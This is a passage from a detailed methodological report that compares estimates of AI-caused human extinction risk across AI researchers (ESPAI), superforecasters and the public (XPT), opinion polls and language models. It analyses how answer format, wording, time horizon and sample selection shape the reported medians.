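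| Group | Median as a percentage | Fall | Median as "1 in X" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1,000-fold (imagined) | 1 in 260,000 |
| AI experts | 3% | 10,000-fold (imagined) | 1 in 330,000 |
| Public | 2% | 600,000-fold (observed) | 1 in 30 million |

In this scenario, the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts, and the public would be by far the least worried. The experts' median of 3 percent is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, so the two groups would switch order if the experts' median fell by a factor more than about eight times as large as the superforecasters' did. The gap between them is therefore reliable only if both groups react to the new format in roughly the same way, or if neither reacts much.

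The public's rank is even less secure. If everyone answered in odds, the public would stay above the superforecasters only if the superforecasters' median fell at least 114,000-fold, to below 1 in 30 million. That won't happen if the institute's employee is right that skilled forecasters would shift much less than the public. His or her argument is the best defence of the superforecasters' numbers, but it implies that the public is more worried than the superforecasters only when everyone answers in percentages.

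AI researchers' answers also depend on the format of the question, despite their knowledge of the field. The 2023 ESPAI asked about dates in two ways and got very different answers, as the 2016 edition had. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found an effect on every prediction question, and noted that there was no clear guidance on which version produced more accurate forecasts. But these effects on dates don't show how far researchers' answers about extinction would fall if they gave odds instead of percentages.

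*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to the right design because it used two formats with both AI researchers and the public. Some people in each sample gave a percentage for a fixed date, and others named a year for a fixed probability. They made separate predictions for AI researchers and for the public. In the percentage format, the researchers' mean was 53 percent for the public and 44 percent for researchers, while the public's mean was 48 percent for researchers and 44 percent for the public. In the year format, the researchers' median was 2040 for the public and about 2050 for researchers, while the public's was 2035 for researchers and 2050 for the public. So each group gave a higher percentage or an earlier year for the other group than for itself. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons between groups, but these answers were near 50 percent, a range most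 people can handle, and few people have any practice with chances of one in a million.

Comparing answers given in different formats is more misleading than using one imperfect format for everyone. Setting the public's 1 in 30 million beside the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would make the public look 114,000 times less worried, even though the same public looked five times more worried when both groups used the same format. Milder versions of this problem are easy to miss. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk chose from ranges of probabilities, and its median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares this with the 5 percent from AI researchers, who typed in their own numbers. It lists the answer format as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, a change in wording and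 the more than two years between the surveys.

### Testing formats on known risks

Researchers can check which format gives more accurate answers for rare events that governments count, but not for extinction. Karger demonstrated this kind of check in the 2024 interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000.

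Here an example raised the estimate and made it more accurate, so examples don't always lower people's answers. Lightning deaths are useful evidence about sting deaths because both are rare outdoor accidents and Rodriguez could reason about which was more common. But they aren't evidence about AI, so in a question about extinction they can only show respondents what a very small number means.

Karger also described a larger experiment, led by the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about unlikely events than others. Karger warned that this might not hold up, because only a few hundred people had given forecasts by then.

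Even a firm result for lightning would be hard to extend to AI extinction, because forecasters can estimate this year's lightning deaths from last year's but have no such count for extinction. Karger suggests moving towards the harder questions gradually, for example by asking for the chance that a random person will die from lightning 50 years from now. Forecasters could still start from past deaths, but they would also have to judge how technology might change the risk.

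## Where does the 5 percent researcher figure come from, and has the public been asked the same question?

The 5 percent figure is the median answer that AI researchers gave in the 2023 edition of ESPAI. It covers disempowerment as well as extinction. No survey seems to have put the same question to a representative sample of the public.

### The questions behind the figure

Grace and colleagues drew their 2,778 respondents from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Early in the survey, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

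At the end, each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Question | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Median and mean in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
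| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 5% and 14% |

Three of the four medians for 2023 are 5 percent. The 2016 edition included only the question about long-run effects, and its median was also 5 percent. AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust to changes in wording. That is partly right, since separate random groups answered different questions and mostly had the same median. But everyone answered the question about long-run effects before the one about extinction, and a person who has just written 5 percent has some reason to write a similar number again. People also like round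 numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent even when many of the answers around it change.

The median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high as the median for the other question without a time limit. This is odd because the loss-of-control question is narrower, so its numbers should have been lower. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with samples of this size, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 edition had the same pattern.

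The narrower question probably drew higher estimates because it describes how the disaster would happen, which makes the disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for rating a specific scenario as more probable than the general event that includes it. No individual researcher made that mistake, because nobody saw both versions, but the group's answers are inconsistent in the same way.

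The question about long-run effects has the opposite problem. "Extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very capable machines would arrive. Both features should raise the answers, unless researchers expect weaker AI to do much of the damage or don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Yet this question had the lowest mean, 9 percent. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which probably held down the highest answers. The researchers' mean estimate is therefore 9 or 19 percent depending on the question, and the median is the steadier number to quote.

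The time limit made little difference. The mean estimate was 14.4 percent for the next 100 years and 16.2 percent with no limit, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, these means place almost nine-tenths of the danger within the next century. Researchers may really believe this, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. Either way, the missing time limit in the best-known version is probably not a major reason why ESPAI's results differ from those of surveys that ask about the risk up to 2100.

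Researchers also disagreed more than a median of 5 percent can suggest. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated from the survey's data that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent for the version about AI advances with no time limit. On each of the three extinction questions, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of 10 percent or more, as did 38 percent on the question about long-run effects.

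Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, while their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 and 10 percent. The 2023 survey invited authors from more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that those from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Perhaps researchers don't think the danger depends much on when high-level machine intelligence arrives.

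### Extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction. A researcher who wrote 5 percent might have meant 4 points for disempowerment and 1 for extinction, or the reverse.

Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction. She also points out that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. People asked about extinction may think of an engineered virus, while those asked about disempowerment may think of governments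 and companies gradually handing decisions to machines.

If all the researchers were consistent, their median for extinction alone would be between 0 and 5 percent, a range that includes the 3 percent from the XPT's AI experts. But their median was higher when the question specified a narrower cause, so it might not be lower for a narrower outcome.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

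About 85 percent of the researchers who received the invitation did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take the 15-minute survey, the median for the whole field would be below 5 percent.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and decided not to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take the perspective of people who believe AI threatens human existence, and argues that this framing promotes the idea. His complaint is mainly about the questions, but if many sceptics also declined, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

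AI Impacts has several replies. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have known they would be asked about extinction. It linked to earlier editions of the survey, but these didn't give the subject much prominence. Some people might have recognised the organisers, whose connections with the AI safety community are public. But in 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She describes this as an informal test, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

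Recipients could still open the survey, dislike what they saw and leave, as Dietterich did. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer. Only the third page mentioned extinction, and many had probably left before reaching it.

About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, and 96 percent of those who saw a typical question answered it. Grace calculates what would follow if the missing people had all been the least worried. If the least worried 5 percent left early and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the extinction question, including them would move the median to what is now about the 45th percentile, where the answer is also 5 percent.

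Her best argument is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample, 5 percent. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, these respondents chose "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little". People who can barely remember thinking about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because the subject alarmed them, and the $50 payment is a more plausible motive. Only about 10 percent of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough limit on how many could have come from the AI safety community.

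Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 percent. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, with 71 percent of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. The 71 percent figure can't be right as it stands, because the same paper puts the group's median for that outcome at 5 percent.

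However, the sample had too few researchers who took their first degree in Asia, which made the overall answers slightly less pessimistic. These researchers were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for graduates from Europe and North America. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population surveyed.

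The researchers who never opened the email could still bias the result. ESPAI's response rates are normal for such a large mailing, and a survey of AI researchers led from University College London got only 4 percent, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out a biased sample. On the question about long-run effects, 42 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than 5 percent. By a rough calculation, if 52 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5 percent. A difference of ten percentage points between people who answer surveys and people who don't is entirely possible, so the true median could well be 3 or 4 percent.

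Getting the median close to zero is much harder. For the median of the whole group to be below 1 percent, more than half of the non-respondents would have to put the chance below 1 percent. That would make them very different from the respondents who had thought little about the subject, at least half of whom gave 5 percent or more.

Dietterich's objection to the framing is harder to test. Half of the respondents answered questions about more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction, so it did not present extinction to everyone as the main issue. But any question about extinction makes people take the possibility seriously for a moment, which may raise their estimates. In principle, this should affect every group asked, including the superforecasters and the public. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt the level of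 the estimates than a comparison between groups that answered the same question.

For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts added a link that let invitees say why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI progress or less attention to present-day problems. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this attitude is.

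### Newer surveys and other kinds of expert

The 5 percent figure comes from answers given in 2023, more than three years ago, so it predates most of the recent progress in AI. There is no newer figure from the same series. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", and Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that month on a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent may think that is far too high and want to stop, while someone who puts it at 20 percent may think a pause would only let less careful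 developers take the lead.

In a related question, the 2023 ESPAI asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 percent the current rate and 38 percent a faster one. The rise from 35 percent to more than half could mean that researchers have become more worried. It could also come from different wording or a different choice of researchers, so it is weak evidence about how they would answer the extinction question now.

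Different kinds of experts can give very different answers. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median of the 59 answers they were allowed to publish was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which was the median among researchers in ESPAI.

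The two questions differed in wording as well as in who answered them. The summit's question had a time limit, which should lower the estimates, but it did not require AI to be the cause, which should raise them. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the downstream effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Still, most of the fivefold difference is probably due to who attended the summit, since people who look into AI risk and decide it is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it.

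In the online discussion of the results, a critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas before polling them. An organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought many attendees had filled in the survey before reading the memos. The memo criticism was mostly about questions of where to spend money. It matters less for the extinction estimates, because the attendees had presumably formed a view on extinction long before.

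The attendees' comments also show that people understand "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time today. If people who work on the subject disagree this much about the word, ESPAI respondents, many of whom had hardly thought about the subject, were probably not all estimating the same thing.

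### Who else has answered the ESPAI question?

Kauk used the closest copy of the question, putting the version about AI advances word for word to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. At their default settings, the models' median answer was 10 percent, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70 percent.

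These answers can't replace a survey of people. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the training data may well have included ESPAI's published results. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgments and suggests that they reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. Estimates rose with price, from about 7 percent for a typical model among the cheapest to 13 percent among the most expensive. Some researchers have used language models in place of human respondents, but doing so on this question would hide the widespread disagreement among people.

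The closest thing to a test on members of the public took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience answered a short survey on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper Soares wrote with one co-author, covers the 89 of about 180 attendees whose answers to both surveys could be matched.

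Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. After the talk, the median was in the 60 to 80 percent range. Compared with their earlier answers, 29 people chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

The survey used ESPAI's wording about AI advances but made two changes. One was to tell people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This excludes futures in which governments step in and prevent a disaster, so it should raise the estimates. A researcher who answered 5 percent in ESPAI might have been counting on such an intervention.

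The survey also replaced the empty box with seven labelled ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", described as very unlikely or impossible, and four of the seven began at 40 percent or higher. Respondents may take a list like this as a hint about which answers are normal. The range from 40 to 60 percent, labelled as roughly a coin flip, was also in the middle of the list, and people without a firm opinion often choose the middle option. The survey can't show how many chose it for that reason, because none of its respondents received the question with an empty box.

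This audience would not have been a representative sample of the public even if the question had been copied exactly, because everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title is a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Suppose that one adult in ten puts the risk at 50 percent and the other nine put it at 2 percent, so that the population median is 2 percent. If the worried people are ten times as likely to attend such a talk, the audience will have ten of them for every nine of the others. Its median will then be 50 percent, 25 times the population's, even though nobody has changed their mind.

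The audience's answers are direct evidence that it was unusual. Almost half had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments or considered themselves experts, and only one person had heard nothing. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Two years of news is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 40 to 93 percent at the same university, though it may explain some of it.

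Before the talk, people who had heard little about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard a lot, so knowledge of the subject does not seem to be what set the audience apart. This makes it difficult to correct the results by giving newcomers more weight, because those who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general.

No general-population survey with the ESPAI wording appears to exist, though one would have been useful for both 2026 papers. The Harvard paper compares its audience's answers on the probability of extinction or disempowerment only with those of AI researchers, and it uses the national poll only for the statement about priorities. Kauk cites the Rethink Priorities survey for the public's views, but that survey asked only about extinction.

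Filling this gap would not cost much. At the $0.76 that Rethink Priorities paid each person, 2,500 Americans could answer a short survey for about $1,900. The question would need the same wording and blank answer box as in ESPAI. A second random group could be asked about extinction alone, to measure how much the disempowerment clause changes the answers. Some researchers would also have to answer again at the same time, at $50 each, because they last answered in October 2023 and the public has since seen the AI progress of 2026.

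## Why do opinion polls make the public look more worried?

Most news about public opinion on AI extinction comes from ordinary opinion polls, whose headline figures are far higher than the medians for AI researchers and superforecasters. In September 2026, 78 percent of American adults in a poll for the news site Politico saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity. In a poll for Yahoo eleven months earlier, 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely. These figures are shares of people, while the researchers' median of 5 percent is a probability. If 53 percent of people call extinction likely, that doesn't mean it has a 53 percent chance of happening, just as a candidate polling at 53 percent doesn't have a 53 percent chance of winning.

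### The Politico and Yahoo polls

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. Together these make up 63 percent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, adds that 15 percent saw a small risk, 7 percent saw none, and the rest, about 15 percent, gave no answer.

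The 78 percent therefore includes everyone who saw any risk. A superforecaster who agreed with the XPT median of 0.38 percent would be counted in it, and so would most AI researchers. The 63 percent is more informative, but its meaning depends on how people understood "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the next option down as a "very small" risk. If that was the wording, someone who put the chance at 5 percent might well have found "moderate" the closer fit.

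News reports paraphrase the question and mention no date, though The Express Tribune writes of AI "eventually" destroying humanity. The reports also use the word "could". A person can be almost certain that a large asteroid could destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely that one will. Some of the 17 percent may have meant only that AI will be powerful enough to destroy humanity.

The poll also followed a week of alarming news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive then called for AI companies to slow down together. About half of the poll's respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, while 26 percent considered them marketing. Respondents who adopted Hubinger's estimate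 could have called the risk either moderate or significant.

The full questionnaire is available for the Yahoo poll. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults "how likely do you think it is" that each of five predictions about AI "will come true at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity". Of the respondents, 20 percent chose "very likely", 34 percent "somewhat likely", 32 percent "not very likely" and 14 percent "not likely at all". (The published total for the first two answers is 53 percent because of rounding.)

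The results list no "not sure" answer for this question, although 17 percent of respondents chose that answer when YouGov asked what effect AI would have on their own lives. People with no opinion about extinction presumably had to pick one of the four answers, and "somewhat likely" is an easy one to pick. Android Central (2025) nevertheless reported in a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, though only the 20 percent who chose "very likely" clearly fit that description.

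### What does "somewhat likely" mean?

Suppose everyone starts saying "somewhat likely" at the same probability, *t*. The poll then measures the share of people whose estimate is at least *t*. If that share is above half, as it was in the Yahoo poll, the public's median estimate must be at least *t*, but YouGov didn't ask anyone what *t* was. In practice, *t* also varies from person to person, so even this conclusion about the median is uncertain.

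The table converts the Yahoo answers into probabilities in two ways. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both keep the four answers in the right order.

| Answer | Share of respondents | If people use high numbers | If people use low numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Somewhat likely | 34% | 60% | 10% |
| Not very likely | 32% | 20% | 1% |
| Not likely at all | 14% | 1% | 0% |
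| **Median estimate** | | **60%** | **10%** |
| **Mean estimate** | | **43%** | **10%** |

The same poll result could therefore come from a public that expects extinction or from one whose median estimate is only twice that of AI researchers. In the 2023 ESPAI, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the low numbers in the table are about right, the comparable share of the public is 53 percent, and the two groups hardly differ.

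Many people probably say "somewhat likely" about events they would put well below 50 percent. In early 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent said the same of an act of God, so at least 32 percent must have said it of both. But humanity can go extinct only once, so two separate causes can't each have a better than even chance of causing its extinction. The figure was 44 percent for AI and 25 percent for an alien invasion, and the 25 percent is probably far more than the share of Americans who really expect aliens to wipe out humanity.

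The Yahoo answers have the same problem. In the question just before the list of predictions, 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. Since 53 percent called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least 6 percent of respondents called this likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. They can't have meant that AI would probably destroy humanity, unless they didn't consider that a mostly negative effect.

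Some respondents may also agree with whatever prediction they are shown. More than half called each of the five predictions likely, including that AI would help to cure cancer and stop climate change. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24 percent must have called both likely. Both could come true, because people can lose control of things less intelligent than themselves, but few respondents can have had that in mind.

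The seriousness of extinction may further lower the probability at which people choose "somewhat likely". Most people would call a 10 percent chance of rain unlikely. But if they were told there was a 10 percent chance of everyone dying, some of them might find "not very likely" too dismissive and choose "somewhat likely" to express alarm.

### Concern and importance

Many polls ask how concerned people are, and the answers are even harder to convert into a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Because the question includes both "could" and "potentially", people can say they are concerned at almost any probability, and even someone who puts the risk at 1 percent has good reason to be.

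In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18 percent of Americans were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities objected that year that respondents might have been reporting how probable they thought this was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72 percent said only a little or not at all.

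Naming AI also seems to increase concern. In a different survey, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46 percent for AI in 2023. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because anyone worried about AI doing this should also be worried about a technology doing it. The surveys took place at different times, but researchers in ESPAI reacted similarly when a question named a more specific cause.

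People mention AI much less often when nobody brings it up. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, asked 300 people recruited through Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Only 24 percent included AI or something close to it, such as robots. The question didn't ask how probable each event was, so someone could leave AI out and still think it fairly dangerous. But the result suggests that many people who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity hadn't been thinking about it beforehand.

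A poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, gives the same impression. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone in the 27 percent ranked other issues higher. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. That may be so, but the same result would also appear if many respondents said "likely" when they meant only that they wouldn't rule extinction out.

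The Argument's 27 percent is about half of Yahoo's 53 percent, probably because the polls used different wording and offered different answers. The Argument surveyed registered voters, while Yahoo surveyed all adults, but that alone can hardly explain such a large difference. The Argument's poll also took place seven months later, but there is no sign that Americans became much calmer about AI in between. A margin of error, such as the 3.1 points published for the Yahoo poll, covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not the effect of the wording.

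These polls are more useful for tracking change, as long as the question stays the same. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. A change in how people understand "concerned" probably doesn't explain this difference, since it would have had to affect only liberals.

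### The two Rethink Priorities surveys

Two surveys from 2023 show how much the results depend on whether people answer in words or numbers. Rethink Priorities recruited both samples through Prolific and adjusted them to the US adult population in the same way. Weighting the samples by how often people used the internet made little difference.

| Feature | April 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
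| Respondents after checks | 2,444 of 2,523 | 2,407 of 2,503 |
| Event | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
| Time horizon | Next 10 years; next 50 years | By 2100 |
| Answer format | Phrases, from "not at all likely" upwards | Percentage |
| Statement on extinction risk shown | No, since it didn't exist yet | Yes |
| Main result | 66% "not at all likely"; 9% (10 years) and 22% (50 years) "moderately likely" or more | Median 15%, mean 26%, most common answer about 1% |

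The April survey was partly a response to YouGov, whose question about AI extinction had no time limit. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might have been thinking of the very distant future. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is a constant one in a thousand each year should give about 7 percent for the next 75 years but 63 percent for the next thousand. The same person should say that extinction will almost certainly happen "at some point in the future".

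Real respondents are unlikely to do this calculation, but in April they did react to the horizon. The share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9 percent for the next 10 years to 22 percent for the next 50. Shortly before, YouGov's question, which had no time horizon, had produced 44 percent. But YouGov's lowest positive answer was "somewhat likely", while Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" for people who thought the risk was small but real. Part of the drop from 44 to 22 percent must come from this extra option.

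The Rethink Priorities report on the June survey gives no time horizon for the 66 percent who answered "not at all likely", but the figure almost certainly refers to the next 10 years. If it referred to the next 50, only 12 percent would have answered "slightly likely", fewer than the 22 percent who chose a higher answer.

Rethink Priorities also asked people in April to guess how many other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. Pollsters use such questions to detect opinions people are embarrassed to admit, on the theory that people will attribute those opinions to others. The median guess was 13 percent and the mean was 18 percent, compared with the 9 percent who gave that answer themselves. Perhaps a few respondents were hiding their worry, or perhaps people overestimate how worried others are. Even if the mean guess were right, fewer than one in five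 Americans would have thought extinction within a decade at least moderately likely.

AI ranked even lower when respondents chose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42 percent, a pandemic 8 percent and AI only 4 percent. Such shares also depend on how many choices people can make. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where people could pick up to three causes, the pandemic's share was 26 percent. The April figure of 4 percent leaves out people who consider AI the second most likely cause, so it understates how many take the risk seriously.

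In the June survey, about six weeks later, half of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 percent or more. That looks like a large change from the 66 percent who said "not at all likely". If the two samples had the same views and the later date made no difference, "not at all likely" would have to cover every answer up to 15 percent and some above it. Few people use the phrase that loosely, so something else must have raised the answers.

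A change in public mood is the least convincing explanation. When Rethink Priorities repeated its April question about daily worry in June, the share of respondents who worried only a little or not at all had fallen from 72 to 68 percent. It calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. News about AI in May may have had some effect, but not nearly enough to explain why the public looks more worried in opinion polls.

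The longer horizon surely matters more than the percentage format. In April, extending the horizon from 10 to 50 years more than doubled the share of worried answers, and in June the horizon was 2100, 77 years away. The format may also have raised the numbers, because people unused to small probabilities can write 10 or 20 when they mean "not very likely". The two surveys can't separate these effects, since Rethink Priorities changed the horizon and the format together.

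The June survey also asked everyone whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, and whether they supported it. Rethink Priorities randomised the order of these two questions but doesn't say whether the extinction question came before or after them. Its report presents the statement first, and the survey probably did too. If so, reading the statement may have raised people's estimates. Everyone was shown the statement, so the size of any effect is unknown.

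Agreement with the statement doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, either. An estimated 59 percent of Americans agreed with it, even though the most common estimate of the risk was about 1 percent. These answers are consistent, because a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make preventing it a priority. People who disagreed didn't necessarily think there was no risk. In a third study, described in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), 36 percent of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and only 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

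The June survey's median, mean and most common answer are all correct summaries, but they could support very different headlines. Many respondents gave answers near zero, including an estimated 13 percent who gave exactly zero, while a large minority gave very high ones. With a median of 15 percent and a mean of 26, the upper half of answers must average at least 37 percent. The median falls between the low and high answers, in a range that relatively few people may have chosen. The public in 2023 was divided more than it was moderately worried, though the median is still the best single number for comparison with other groups.

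The same answers also make Politico's 78 percent look much less surprising. If 13 percent of Americans gave a chance of exactly zero in June 2023, then 87 percent gave some chance above zero. Among those who answered Politico's question, 78 out of every 85, or 92 percent, saw some risk. That is only about five percentage points higher, after three years of news and a week of dire warnings from AI companies.

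### Can the newer polls be converted into numbers?

No survey of a general population since June 2023 seems to have asked for a percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction. The LEAP panel's public members gave percentages in 2026, but for catastrophe rather than extinction. The 15 percent figure is therefore still the most recent of its kind for Americans, and it predates most of the AI systems people now use.

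YouGov's early 2023 poll can be used to update the median estimate very roughly. In that poll, 44 percent of Americans called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, and a few weeks later half of Americans put the probability at 15 percent or more. If both samples held the same views, people started saying "somewhat likely" at a little over 15 percent, perhaps at 20. Yahoo's 53 percent would then mean that by October 2025 the median had risen from just below that threshold to just above it, perhaps by five percentage points.

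This estimate could easily be wrong. YouGov's question had no time limit, the June respondents had seen the statement, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final to some people than "human extinction". A pollster could get a much better estimate by asking a sample about the same event by the same date, with half answering in words and half in percentages.

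## How much of the gap disappears when the wording is matched?

The public looks by far the most worried group in the best-known figures, which come from separate studies. The median estimate was 15 percent among US adults surveyed by Rethink Priorities, 5 percent among AI researchers in ESPAI, and 0.38 percent among superforecasters in the XPT. When all three groups in the XPT answered the same question, the public's median was 2 percent, below the AI experts' 3 percent but above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The table shows the ratios between the groups' medians. Its last column uses the forecasts that experts and superforecasters made before their debates, when their medians were 6 and 0.5 percent.

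| Ratio of medians | Separate studies | XPT, after debates | XPT, before debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public to AI researchers or experts | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Public to superforecasters | 39 | 5.3 | 4 |
| AI researchers or experts to superforecasters | 13 | 7.9 | 12 |

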